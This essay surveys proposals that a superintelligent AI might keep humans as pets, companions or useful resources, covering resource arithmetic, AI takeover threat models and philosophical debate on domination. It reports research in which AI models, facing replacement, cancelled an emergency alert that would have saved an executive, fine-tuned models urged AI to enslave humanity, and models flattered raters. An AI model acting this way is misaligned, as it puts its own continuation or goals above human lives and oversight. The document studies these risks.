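# What Humans Could Offer Advanced AI: Pets, Sources of Information, Hybrids and Other Proposed Roles

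## The question, and four tests for any proposed role

Since the nineteenth century, writers have asked what place people would have once machines became more capable than them. Some have answered that an advanced AI would keep humans because it had a use for them, whether as pets, as something to study, as a source of information, as a safeguard against problems it could not foresee, as workers, or as the biological half of a merged mind. These proposals vary in how seriously they were meant, and few explain in detail what the AI would want or why only humans could provide it.

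Most of them concern superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. This definition is informal, as are most others. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the literature on artificial general intelligence, found that most accounts of runaway growth in machine intelligence never define "intelligence" exactly.

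What the AI wants matters more for these proposals. An agent's terminal values are the things it wants for their own sake. Anything else has at most instrumental value, meaning that it helps the agent get something else it wants. Most people value their friends terminally and bus timetables instrumentally. Saying that an AI "wants" something here means only that its actions steer towards that outcome, as a chess program's moves steer the game towards a win. This implies nothing about feelings, and the arguments about superintelligence don't depend on a stronger sense of the word.

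The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, a deliberately silly case of an AI whose only terminal value is making as many paperclips as possible. That value has no connection to human welfare, so anything the AI does for people is a means to more paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, including this one. He and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro also argue, in work that Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, that acquiring resources helps with almost any goal. If both claims are right, a paperclip maximiser could endanger people without being hostile to them, because it could use the matter and energy they live on to make paperclips.

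### Needing people and caring about people

In 2012, while collecting material for the survey's first version, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), Kaj Sotala asked readers online for help with a category called "They Will Need Us". It covered claims that AI poses no great risk because it will always need something humans have and will therefore preserve them. He had only two sources but was certain he had heard the argument more often than that. One source was Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. Sotala left out arguments from trade because he already had enough of them. He wanted cases in which an AI that destroyed humanity would lose something essentially irreplaceable.

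That is a high bar, and several of the proposals could manage with less. Humans might only have to be worth their keep.

Some similar arguments don't require humans to be useful. The Sotala and Yampolskiy survey includes one writer's view that AIs would have no particular motive to act against people. It also includes the economist Robin Hanson's view that humans and AIs could both have reason to uphold a shared legal order, under which humanity might live on accumulated wealth, somewhat like a retired person.

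By contrast, if an AI valued human welfare for its own sake, people would not have to outperform a rival to stay alive, just as a child does not have to outperform other children for its parents to keep it. But an AI could care slightly, or care about something close to human welfare, and still produce a terrible result, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI with some preference for conservation might preserve a version of humanity that it had altered to its taste, much as people who love nature might still eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI with a small preference for free people getting what they want might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky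 and Soares offer these as examples of the many ways an AI's care could fail to serve human welfare, not as predictions.

An AI could care about people as an end or need them as a means to something else. The distinction is less clear for pets, because an AI that enjoyed human company for its own sake would have a terminal value involving humans but might still prefer different humans to the ones that exist.

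### The substitution objection

The standard reply to "they will need us" is that something else would do the job better. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument at length in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. They use the example of an AI that loves symmetry because "symmetry" sounds less appealing than "truth" or "beauty", which makes the reasoning easier to inspect.

Suppose a company trains a superintelligence and it turns out to love symmetry. It would still have a reason to get rid of humans, even though human bodies are symmetrical from left to right and humans produce many car wheels. The atoms in a human body could form something more symmetrical, and the atoms in human civilisation could form factories that make symmetrical objects faster. The same reasoning applies to the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity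 even though there are better generators.

Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose, for the sake of argument, that the AI has some peculiar notion of symmetry by which humans score extremely well. They argue that the people alive today would still not be the highest possible scorers, so the AI would do better by cloning the most symmetrical person it could find or by engineering new people. It also wouldn't let them wander about, because it could store them compactly, with few resources, and have room for more.

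Farmed chickens are the real-world comparison. Humanity has no more efficient way to make eggs than a hen, so hens have already passed the test that humans would probably fail, but this has done them little good. Companies that cared mainly about egg count kept hens in very unpleasant conditions because those were the cheapest, and breeders changed the animals so much that some modern chickens grow breasts too large for them to walk. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that pressure for better treatment comes from people who care about chickens at least a little, not from the desire for eggs. The need for an animal can also end. Start-ups are trying to make beef without cattle, and if people were better at rearranging atoms, there would be far fewer cows.

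*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the same companion, argues that an AI would keep humanity only if humans were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences. It answers the suggestion that human input would be valuable for its diversity by saying that a superintelligence could design a wide range of AI minds that would be more varied than humans and take fewer resources to run. It also objects that people start from an outcome they like and look for a reason an AI might want it, when they should start from what the AI wants and work out what it would do.

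The objection is strong, though "the best way" is stricter than it needs to be. Humans could have a place if they added something to what the substitutes supply, even if they were worse than the substitutes at nearly everything. A city with a good railway still runs buses, because they reach streets the trains do not. The argument also assumes an AI that can rearrange matter more or less at will, and there would be some period before an AI could do that. The chicken analogy is about incentives and isn't evidence of what an AI would want, but it does show by example that a creature can be indispensable and still live badly.

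### The four tests

The symmetry story goes wrong for humans at several points, and each raises a question to ask about any other proposed role.

1. *What must the AI value?* A role protects people only if the AI has a goal that the role serves. Some roles need a quite particular taste, such as a liking for company. Others claim to serve nearly any goal, the making of paperclips included, and those would be worth much more if they worked, since nobody would have to instil the right taste first.
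2. *What are the substitutes?* A substitute is anything that could do for the AI what humans are supposed to do, at lower cost or to a higher standard. It might be a machine, a simulation, a recording, an engineered animal or a different kind of human. The comparison has to be with what a superintelligence could build, which may be a long way from anything on sale now.
3. *How many humans are needed, and in what condition?* A use for a thousand people is no reason to keep eight billion. A use for human brains, or human cells, is no reason to keep anyone free or even awake.
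4. *How long does the need last?* An AI that needs people until it has finished a factory, or until it has learned what it wanted to know, has no reason of that kind to keep them afterwards.

A proposal can do well on one test and badly on another. Hens, for example, do very well on substitutes, for now, but terribly on condition. A role that fails on numbers may still save somebody, which matters when the alternative is extinction, but is much less than most people hope for when they propose it.

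### What keeping humans would cost

Human bodies contain very little of Earth's material. Eight billion people at an average of about 50 kilograms have a combined mass of 4 × 10^11 kilograms, roughly 10^-13 of Earth's mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms. Alexey Turchin estimated usefulness instead of mass in *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), an open letter meant to persuade even a paperclip maximiser that people are worth more to it alive. He put the expected utility of human atoms to an AI at less than "10E-11", presumably meaning 10^-11 of whatever it could achieve in total. By either measure, the atoms alone are a poor reason to kill people.

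Habitat costs more. Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 × 10^6 metres and sits at a distance d of about 1.5 × 10^11 metres from the Sun. It blocks a disc of area πR² out of a sphere of area 4πd², so the share of sunlight that it catches is

R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10,

or a little under half a billionth. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this figure in a 2024 essay about a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that would capture the Sun's whole output. An AI that built one and left a gap for Earth would give up about that share of its energy income.

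Yudkowsky estimates that a human body runs on 100 watts and all of humanity on 800 gigawatts, which is about 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output, ignoring the energy lost in producing food. That is about 200,000 times less than the sunlight an AI would give up by leaving Earth in daylight. The energy needed to keep humans therefore depends enormously on how the AI keeps them, and keeping them on the least energy looks a lot like keeping hens in battery cages.

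All these numbers are tiny, but Yudkowsky's essay argues that this is no reason to expect a superintelligence to let people be. He was responding to people who want AI development to go faster, some of whom had suggested that it would hardly notice what it gave up. He compares it to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Roughly half a billionth of Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he can afford to. If he spent $77 on things at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on than that. Readers objected that Arnault gives to charity, about 0.1% of his wealth by one commenter's estimate. But he gives to causes he has some reason to favour, and Yudkowsky's point was that his giving depends almost entirely on what he wants to support and very little on how rich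 he is.

The same point can be written as an inequality. Let c be the share of its resources that an AI spends on keeping humans, and let v be what humans add to its goal, beyond what the substitutes already supply, as a share of everything it could achieve. If each unit of resources is worth about as much to the AI as the next, keeping humans is worthwhile only when v > c. Humans may add nothing, as is probably the case for a paperclip maximiser with good factories, but when c is small, even a tiny v is enough. If humans improved an AI's whole enterprise by one part in a billion, that would be worth twice as much to it as Earth's sunlight. Proposals that treat people as a source of information or a precaution rely on this kind of arithmetic. Their weakness is that the AI would choose whichever option used the fewest resources. If a thousand people or a good archive supplied the same one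 part in a billion, the other eight billion people would add nothing.

If an AI cares about people even slightly, it matters more that keeping them alive would take few resources. Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a wholly indifferent AI would kill people in the course of using the Sun and the biosphere. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that killing humans might gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a very weak preference about human survival, for or against, would outweigh the gain. He put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover closer to 50% than 99%. Soares answered that his post covered only an indifferent AI. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but expected such an AI to build an optimised imitation of them. *Notes on fatalities from AI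 takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is closer to Christiano's view, concluding that large fractions of people would die but that literal extinction seems unlikely. These are all informed guesses. The disagreement is about what an AI would care about, and a use for humans would be a separate reason to keep them alive.

### Why the price is highest at the start

The figure of half a billionth is a fraction of the Sun's total output. An AI that has only just escaped human control has no Dyson sphere to capture that output. It can reach only Earth, where people live all over the planet, and leaving them their land, air and water means giving up a large part of what it could use. Christiano thinks that by-products of rapid industry wrecking Earth's climate are a more plausible and more important danger than the loss of sunlight. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would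 slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year.

How much a month's delay matters to an AI depends on its situation. If the universe within its reach shrinks over some ten billion years, as distant galaxies recede, waiting a month loses it about 10^-11 of the total. A patient AI with no competitors could accept that loss, but an AI at war with another AI could not wait, because a lead of a couple of days might decide which of them gets most of everything. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

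Soares adds two temptations that an AI might face early on. Burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he quotes this figure from memory and does not vouch for it. Also, people who have built one superintelligence might build a second, which gives the first a reason to remove them before they do. One commenter replied that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to each person with a trivial share of its resources, but that applies only once the society is advanced, and these temptations arise earlier.

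Keeping people therefore becomes less of a sacrifice for an AI over time, but the AI probably also needs them less. In the first years it may depend on human workers in power stations and chip factories, but the land people occupy is also most valuable to it then. Much later it could house everyone for a billionth of its income, but by then it could also build replacements for most of what people had provided. A proposal that combines the early need with the later, smaller sacrifice doesn't describe any period in which the AI would choose to keep people.

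## Humans as pets or companions

Most people who own a dog would keep it even if it did nothing useful. Similarly, if an AI kept people because it liked them, nothing it could build later would remove that reason, so the pet proposal avoids a difficulty that affects the others. But it requires an AI with this particular taste, which a paperclip maximiser, for example, would not have.

### From Minsky to the Gresham lecture

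The best-known early version is a remark attributed to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted it in *Meet Shaky, the first electronic person* (*Life*, 20 November 1970), an article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky warned against putting computers in charge of the economy or nuclear defences before people knew how to control them. Such a computer might rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations, and people might never get control back. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." He did not explain why a computer would want pets.

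Minsky may not have said exactly that. Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, records that he later maintained the article had misquoted him. His complaint is usually linked to a different quotation, a forecast that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years, and it is unclear whether he ever disowned the line about pets. There are other reasons to be wary of the article. Darrach gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and he suggests that a robot with a vocabulary of about 100 words could, with the right equipment, explore the moon for months.

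Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told *Omni* magazine in 1987 that he imagined a time when people would be to robots "what dogs are to humans", and that he was rooting for the machines. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* revived the remark. In March 2015, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants. By June he expected them to become pets and thought it might be pleasant. He said he had started feeding his dog fillet steak because he wanted to treat it as he would want to be treated. Elon Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson the same year that people would be like a pet Labrador if they were lucky. In 2016 he said he didn't like the idea of being a house cat, and gave this as a reason to connect brains to computers.

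The economist Tyler Cowen reverses the comparison in Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023), with chatbots as the dogs. Dogs made humans fond of them without planning to, and humans now pay for their toys and surgery. People fed and bred the friendly dogs and put down many of the nasty ones, so friendliness spread. Dogs as a whole benefited, even though owners spay many of them. Cowen expects chatbots that please their users to "reproduce" in a similar way, through recommendations and marketing. He thinks people will end up spending too much money on machines that love them a bit too much. He also asks why so many arguments about advanced AI start by assuming that humans and AI have nothing to gain from trade.

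Part of this has already happened. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, and that training on such ratings can encourage flattery. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. But Cowen's model describes a period in which humans decide which systems continue. Unlike dogs, a superintelligence might be able to do without people, and once it does the choosing, humans will have to be likeable to it.

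Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that domestication is more likely than extinction. An AI that wanted to survive would need people to pay its server bills and keep squirrels from chewing through its cables, and trying to exterminate them would start a guerrilla war. It would do better to find human partners and reward them. The commentary imagines that compliant people would ride in robotaxis and private aircraft, while felons, dissidents, disruptive drunks and their families would gradually lose access to services. This is opinion without data, and the point about squirrels holds only until the AI has robots that can repair cables.

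Matt Jones, a computer scientist at Swansea University, describes how people could become AI's pets even without a superintelligence. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) says domestication happens through comfort. Wolves came close to human campfires for warmth and scraps, and over generations some of them became dogs. He compares those campfires to AI systems that analyse babies' cries, track employees' moods and watch over old people at home. He then compares possible human futures to the lives of different pets. A person who lives like a dog has groceries ordered automatically and illnesses caught before the first symptom, but gradually loses the habit of providing for themselves. A person who lives like a cat can refuse the AI's help and leave. People who live like reptiles choose within limits somebody else has designed, those who live like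 birds are safe in cages too small for their abilities, and those who live like fish are healthy as long as nothing goes wrong with the tank. Jones is warning about products that people design and buy, so his lecture provides little evidence about what an AI would want.

These writers have at least three relationships in mind. An AI might enjoy human company, as owners enjoy a dog's. Humans might make themselves agreeable to an AI that didn't especially like them at first, as the wolves at the campfire did with humans. Or an AI might look after people for their own good, as a parent does a child. These relationships require different things of the AI and protect people to different degrees.

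### Why people keep pets

One explanation is that pets set off responses that evolved for babies. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that certain features make adults want to care for whatever has them: a large head relative to the body, a high forehead, big eyes set low in the face, round cheeks and clumsy movements. Human infants and puppies both have these features. John Archer's *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997) takes the idea further by comparing pets to cuckoos. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick because it responds to the chick's gape and begging calls, even when the chick has grown larger than the warbler. Archer argues that pets exploit human parental care in much the same way, although owners benefit more than warblers do.

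Some physical evidence supports this. Miho Nagasawa and colleagues reported in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (2015) that owners whose dogs gazed at them for longer had a larger rise in oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants. They did not find the effect with hand-raised wolves. For *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019), Juliane Kaminski and colleagues dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves. The dogs had a well-developed muscle that raises the inner eyebrow and makes the eyes look larger and sadder, while the wolves had only a few stray fibres in its place. The samples were small, but the result fits an earlier finding by Bridget Waller and colleagues that shelter dogs that made this movement more often found homes sooner.

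Instinct can't fully explain why people keep pets. Pet-keeping varies a great deal between societies, and the psychologist Harold Herzog has argued that culture explains much of it, since breeds come in and out of fashion as baby names do. People also get pets because they are lonely or because their children want what their friends have. But these too are the motives of a social animal that spent a long childhood depending on others.

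### What would give an AI the same drive

An AI has no infants, and no ancestors whose survival depended on feeding infants. Any liking it had for human company would have to come from how people built it.

Training on human approval is one way an AI could come to want something connected with people. Developers adjust chatbots to produce more of the answers people rate highly. But a system trained this way might want only the signs of approval and have no interest in the people giving them. A warbler's drive to feed its young is tied to their gape and calls, so a cuckoo chick can satisfy it. Similarly, if an AI's drive were tied to expressions of delight, simulated users who were always delighted would satisfy it better than real users, who are sometimes bored or absent.

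An AI could also acquire a taste for companions from human writing. Language models learn by predicting text written by people who love their friends and their animals, and some of that attitude might carry over. This is a reason to expect an AI's tastes to be closer to human tastes than a paperclip maximiser's are. It is unclear how much of the attitude would survive further training, or how the taste would change once the AI could satisfy it in ways no human author could.

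An AI that really liked company might still replace humans with better companions. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page from the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, notes that many of the remaining horses survive because people like them. It argues that fewer real horses would be left if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. A superintelligence could presumably design better company than the average human.

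The comparison leaves out attachment to individuals. Someone who loves a particular dog won't exchange it for a better one, and an AI that became attached to people in this way would have a reason to keep the ones it knew. But this attachment lasts only as long as the individual does. An owner who would never replace an old dog still chooses the next puppy, usually from a breed that earlier owners shaped to their liking.

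### What breeding did to foxes

The clearest experiment on this kind of shaping began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the work with him and took over after his death, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). They started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month to six or seven months, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenters then graded the foxes. Those that fled or bit went into the lowest class, those that tolerated handling but weren't friendly into the next, and those that wagged their tails and whined at the experimenter into the highest.

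The researchers selected the foxes only for tameness, typically letting no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They kept the foxes in cages with little human contact so that any change in behaviour would be inherited rather than trained. By the sixth generation they had to add a new top class, the "domesticated elite", for pups that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. In the tenth generation 18% of pups were elite, and in the twentieth 35%. By the time Trut wrote, some 30 to 35 generations in, the share was 70 to 80%.

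The foxes' bodies also changed. Trut reported that stress hormone levels roughly halved within 12 generations. White patches, curled tails and floppy ears appeared, and later shorter legs and misaligned jaws, although nobody had selected for these traits. Biologists took this as support for a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that appears together in many species once people breed them for tameness.

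Later critics attacked this part. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred them since the late nineteenth century. Some of those foxes were already friendly, and some had white patches. Belyaev had therefore not started with wild animals, and several of the famous traits were older than his experiment. Trut's own figures are also a reason for caution. A white patch on the head occurred in about 12% of the selected foxes and under 1% of the ordinary farm foxes, but floppy ears were rare in both groups, at around 0.2%. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied in *Straw Foxes* (2020) that the critics had demanded more of the syndrome than its supporters claim.

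This criticism does not undermine the evidence that the foxes' behaviour changed. The selected foxes and the ordinary farm foxes had the same origins, but only the selected ones began to greet strangers as spaniels do. An owner who selects strongly for one trait can greatly change how a population behaves within a few decades.

Applying the same rule to people would take longer. Belyaev's foxes reached their tenth generation in roughly a decade, at a little over a year per generation. Ten human generations of 25 years each would take 250 years. That would be some protection against an impatient breeder, but not against a superintelligence, which could wait or edit genes directly. People can also learn to be tame within a lifetime if tameness is rewarded, without any breeding programme. In the Mercatus Center's forecast, for example, compliant people are rewarded with robotaxis.

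Whether the AI enjoyed human company or merely tolerated agreeable humans, it would have a reason to change people. People breed pets for the features they like, and the results can be bad for the animal even when its owner is fond of it. Many pugs and French bulldogs, for example, struggle to breathe because they were bred to have the flat, baby-like faces that people like. Fondness for the altered animal also does not extend to the original. There are several hundred million dogs and perhaps a quarter of a million wolves. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, while people were keeping enormous numbers of its descendants.

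There are exceptions, such as national parks and the United States government's return of wolves to Yellowstone in 1995. But the people responsible wanted to let animals live in the wild rather than keep them as pets. An AI's liking for humans would have the same effect only if it valued humans as they are or valued what humans themselves want.

### A parent instead of an owner

Parental care looks better in this respect, because a good parent wants the child to do well by the child's own standards and does not replace it with a more appealing one. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, based a proposal on this kind of care at the Ai4 conference in August 2025. He thinks trying to keep a superintelligence submissive will fail, because something much cleverer than its keepers will find ways around them. He could think of only one case of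 a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore suggested that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct, though he admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

Hinton did answer an obvious worry, that a superintelligence able to rewrite itself would delete its maternal instinct. A mother offered a pill that would stop her caring about her baby would refuse it, because she cares about the baby now and can see what would happen to it. Most AI mothers, he argued, would keep the instinct for the same reason. The logic is sound, but it applies to any terminal value, so an AI with a slightly wrong version of the maternal instinct would protect that version just as firmly.

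Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet dataset, said at the same conference that Hinton's proposal was the wrong way to frame the problem, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, thought building cooperative relationships between people and AIs was more promising than instilling human values. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, was more sympathetic. He described the proposal as a simplified form of his own, in which engineers build an AI that can act only to fulfil the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. These include empathy and also submission to humans, an approach Hinton had given up on.

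The biology also supports Hinton's proposal less than it seems to. Babies influence their mothers, for example by crying, but parents make the decisions, so "controls" is too strong a word. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence in *Mother Nature* (1999) that human mothers have often neglected or abandoned newborns when food or help was scarce. Maternal care is strong but conditional, and it took a very long time to evolve. Engineers would be trying to produce an unconditional version quickly, in a different kind of mind, and presumably without many attempts. Hinton's proposal is better than the pet comparison as a description of what people should hope an AI wants, but it gives no independent reason to expect that an AI will want it.

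### The argument from slight concern

An AI might keep humans alive without anything as strong as a maternal instinct. Paul Christiano argues that keeping humans would take very little of an AI's resources, so even a very weak preference for their survival could be enough. If it took around a billionth of those resources, an AI that cared about people a millionth as much as its main project would be willing to use a thousand times what was needed.

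Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024, according to the American Pet Products Association, or about half a percent of US GDP. That share is about ten million times the share of the Sun's energy that an AI would give up by leaving Earth in sunlight.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect AIs to care slightly about what existing beings want. AIs learn from people, and many people will make a small sacrifice so that a weaker creature can have what it wants. AIs may also end up with a jumble of values rather than a single one, and if there are enough of them, it would not be surprising for this slight concern to be included.

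Nate Soares doubts that humans are a good example of this. In discussions on the forum LessWrong in 2023, he considered an offer to satisfy the preferences of all the fish for a few dollars. He might accept, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into something more and learn about friendship, even though no fish had asked for that, because his concern for fish is tangled up with his other values. He therefore expects that an AI with a slight concern for humans would build an improved imitation of them.

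This would repeat the fox experiment at the scale of a civilisation. Slight concern from an AI is enough for humans to survive, but only if it is concern for the people who exist and for what they want. The object of the concern matters much more than the amount. Christiano regards respect for the wishes of existing beings as a fairly natural thing for a mind to acquire, while Soares regards it as one narrow possibility among a great many. Neither has a way to measure how likely a mind is to acquire it, and they disagree mostly about how AI training generalises. On the evidence so far, it seems reasonable to think that slight concern makes total extinction less likely but does little for the survival of people in their present form.

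### How current models weigh human welfare

Researchers have begun to measure what language models appear to value. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, varying the order and repeating the question. They then looked for a set of utilities that would account for the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

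P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model answered at random or kept contradicting itself, no set of utilities would fit well. The fit was good, and it was better for more capable models.

Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to estimate how many people of one nationality a model treated as equivalent to one person of another, by asking about different numbers of lives. GPT-4o's choices implied, probably without OpenAI intending it, that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones and that the model's own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

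These numbers may not describe anything stable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that such results depend heavily on how the researcher asks the question. If a model must choose between two groups, its choices can look like a ranking even if it favors neither. When Khan and colleagues let the model say it had no preference, much of the apparent ranking disappeared.

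Other tests set human safety against the AI's own interests. Manuel Herrador's *The PacifAIst Benchmark* (2025) tested eight models on 700 such scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, choosing the option that favoured humans about 90% of the time, while GPT-5 did so about 79% of the time. Models usually say human lives matter more than their own continuation, which is encouraging, but developers train them to say so, and a multiple-choice answer has no consequences.

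Tests in which models can act are less reassuring. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, put 16 models in charge of email at invented companies and had them discover that an executive planned to replace them. In one deliberately extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with falling oxygen and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario to leave the models few other options and knew of no such behaviour in real use, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would do this, but it does show that stated concern for human life can give way to another goal.

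The concern can also change quickly. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, a task with no mention of human welfare. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. *Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026.

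So current models appear to have picked up something like concern for people, as Christiano's argument would predict, and in their answers it is far above one part in a billion. These experiments mostly don't address Soares's objection, because they test whether a model would save people or sacrifice them. To test the objection, researchers would have to offer a model the chance to replace people with others it liked better, and find out whether it minded replacing them.

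## Whether a well-kept pet's life would be acceptable

Suppose an AI kept people as pets and was always kind to them. It liked the people who already exist, didn't breed them into anything else, and gave them good food, medicine and company. Steve Wozniak thought a life like that might be pleasant. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *AI & Society* that people should not want it, however kind the AI was.

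*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024), a reply in the same journal, argues that whether a pet's life would be acceptable matters even to someone who expects a worse outcome. People board planes knowing that a few crash, because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrible days, they could decide to stay at home without looking up how often planes crash. Likewise, if the best people can hope for from superintelligence is a bad life as pets, they can decide against building it without knowing the odds of extinction.

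### Freedom as having no master

Sparrow builds on the philosopher Philip Pettit, the main developer of the modern republican theory of freedom. "Republican" refers to the Roman republic and its later admirers, not to any modern party. On this theory, people are free when nobody dominates them. To dominate someone is to have the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used.

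Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares this with two older theories. For Thomas Hobbes, an obstacle takes away freedom only if it stops people from doing what they want, which has the odd result that a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Isaiah Berlin required every option to be open, including those a person doesn't want. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to close an option at will. A Roman slave with an indulgent master might go years without an order, but he did as he wished only because the master allowed it. Pettit says much the same of workers whose employers can fire them at will.

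In Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the people affected have no control over it, whether or not it is cruel or irrational. A tax inspector interferes with people's choices, but not arbitrarily if voters can change the tax law or remove the government.

Sparrow applies the definition to a friendly superintelligence, which could interfere in almost anything people did, and they could not stop it. It would still have this power however kindly it used it. Similarly, a dog may have the run of the house, but only while its owner allows it. Being a pet therefore involves domination even if nothing bad ever happens to the pet.

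A kind AI might ask people what they wanted and then do only that. Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but he thinks citizens must also be able to stop their government, as a last resort by overthrowing it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence.

A promise of permanent kindness does not satisfy him either, because the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. He would make an exception for an AI designed to be incapable of wanting to, but he doubts that anyone could build one, or that something so limited would count as an agent. He also points out that making its motives permanent would make permanent any mistakes it made about people's interests. Pettit makes a similar exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he holds that a powerful person's self-restraint reduces domination only if it is disabling, like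 a deep-seated neurosis.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which says that free people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence and would work to please it as dogs work to please their owners.

He concludes that making AI friendly would not solve the problem, because superintelligence would make people slaves either way. In a talk that Meckien (2024) summarises in *Why We Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, he said that anyone who sees a real risk of superintelligence should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He allows that people might have reason to accept being pets in some circumstances, but the benefits would have to be spectacular.

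### Luck's reply

Luck restates the argument as three premises:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want that, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

He then replaces the superintelligence with God, meaning a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good, and finds that Sparrow's reasons still apply. God is benevolent, but people don't control what he does. He might listen to them, but they could not depose him and could hardly look him in the eye as equals. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist. This is a problem for people who would welcome a God, but others can accept both conclusions.

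Luck can also use the comparison to answer Sparrow's doubt about agency. A perfectly good God could not want to do wrong, and most people could not form a real desire to torture a child for fun, yet nobody concludes that they aren't agents. An AI that could not want to harm people might therefore be an agent too. This is a good point. Sparrow and Pettit both make an exception for such an AI, so a great deal depends on whether anyone could build one.

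Luck questions the first premise, not the claim that an ordinary friendly superintelligence would dominate people and reduce their freedom. He imagines two futures in which new technologies make people decadent and fearful, and they set out to destroy or subdue every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In one future, humanity has a friendly AI that cannot act against human interests. In the other, the AI can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", with as much freedom as they can have while something is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

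He finds support in the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing it completely would deprive the children of intimacy and good care.

Neither of Luck's examples shows that a pet's life would be acceptable. The victims in his first future are aliens, so that example supports only stopping people from harming others, as the police do. A pet's owner has more control than that, including over what the pet eats and whether it has young. Parents' control ends when their children grow up, and other people can intervene if parents abuse it. Luck's own example of justified interference is stopping a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but nobody could stop a superintelligence in the same way.

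Luck thinks a friendly superintelligence might be very bad, and he is not confident that it would be the right kind of agent to have this power. He claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not be what made it bad.

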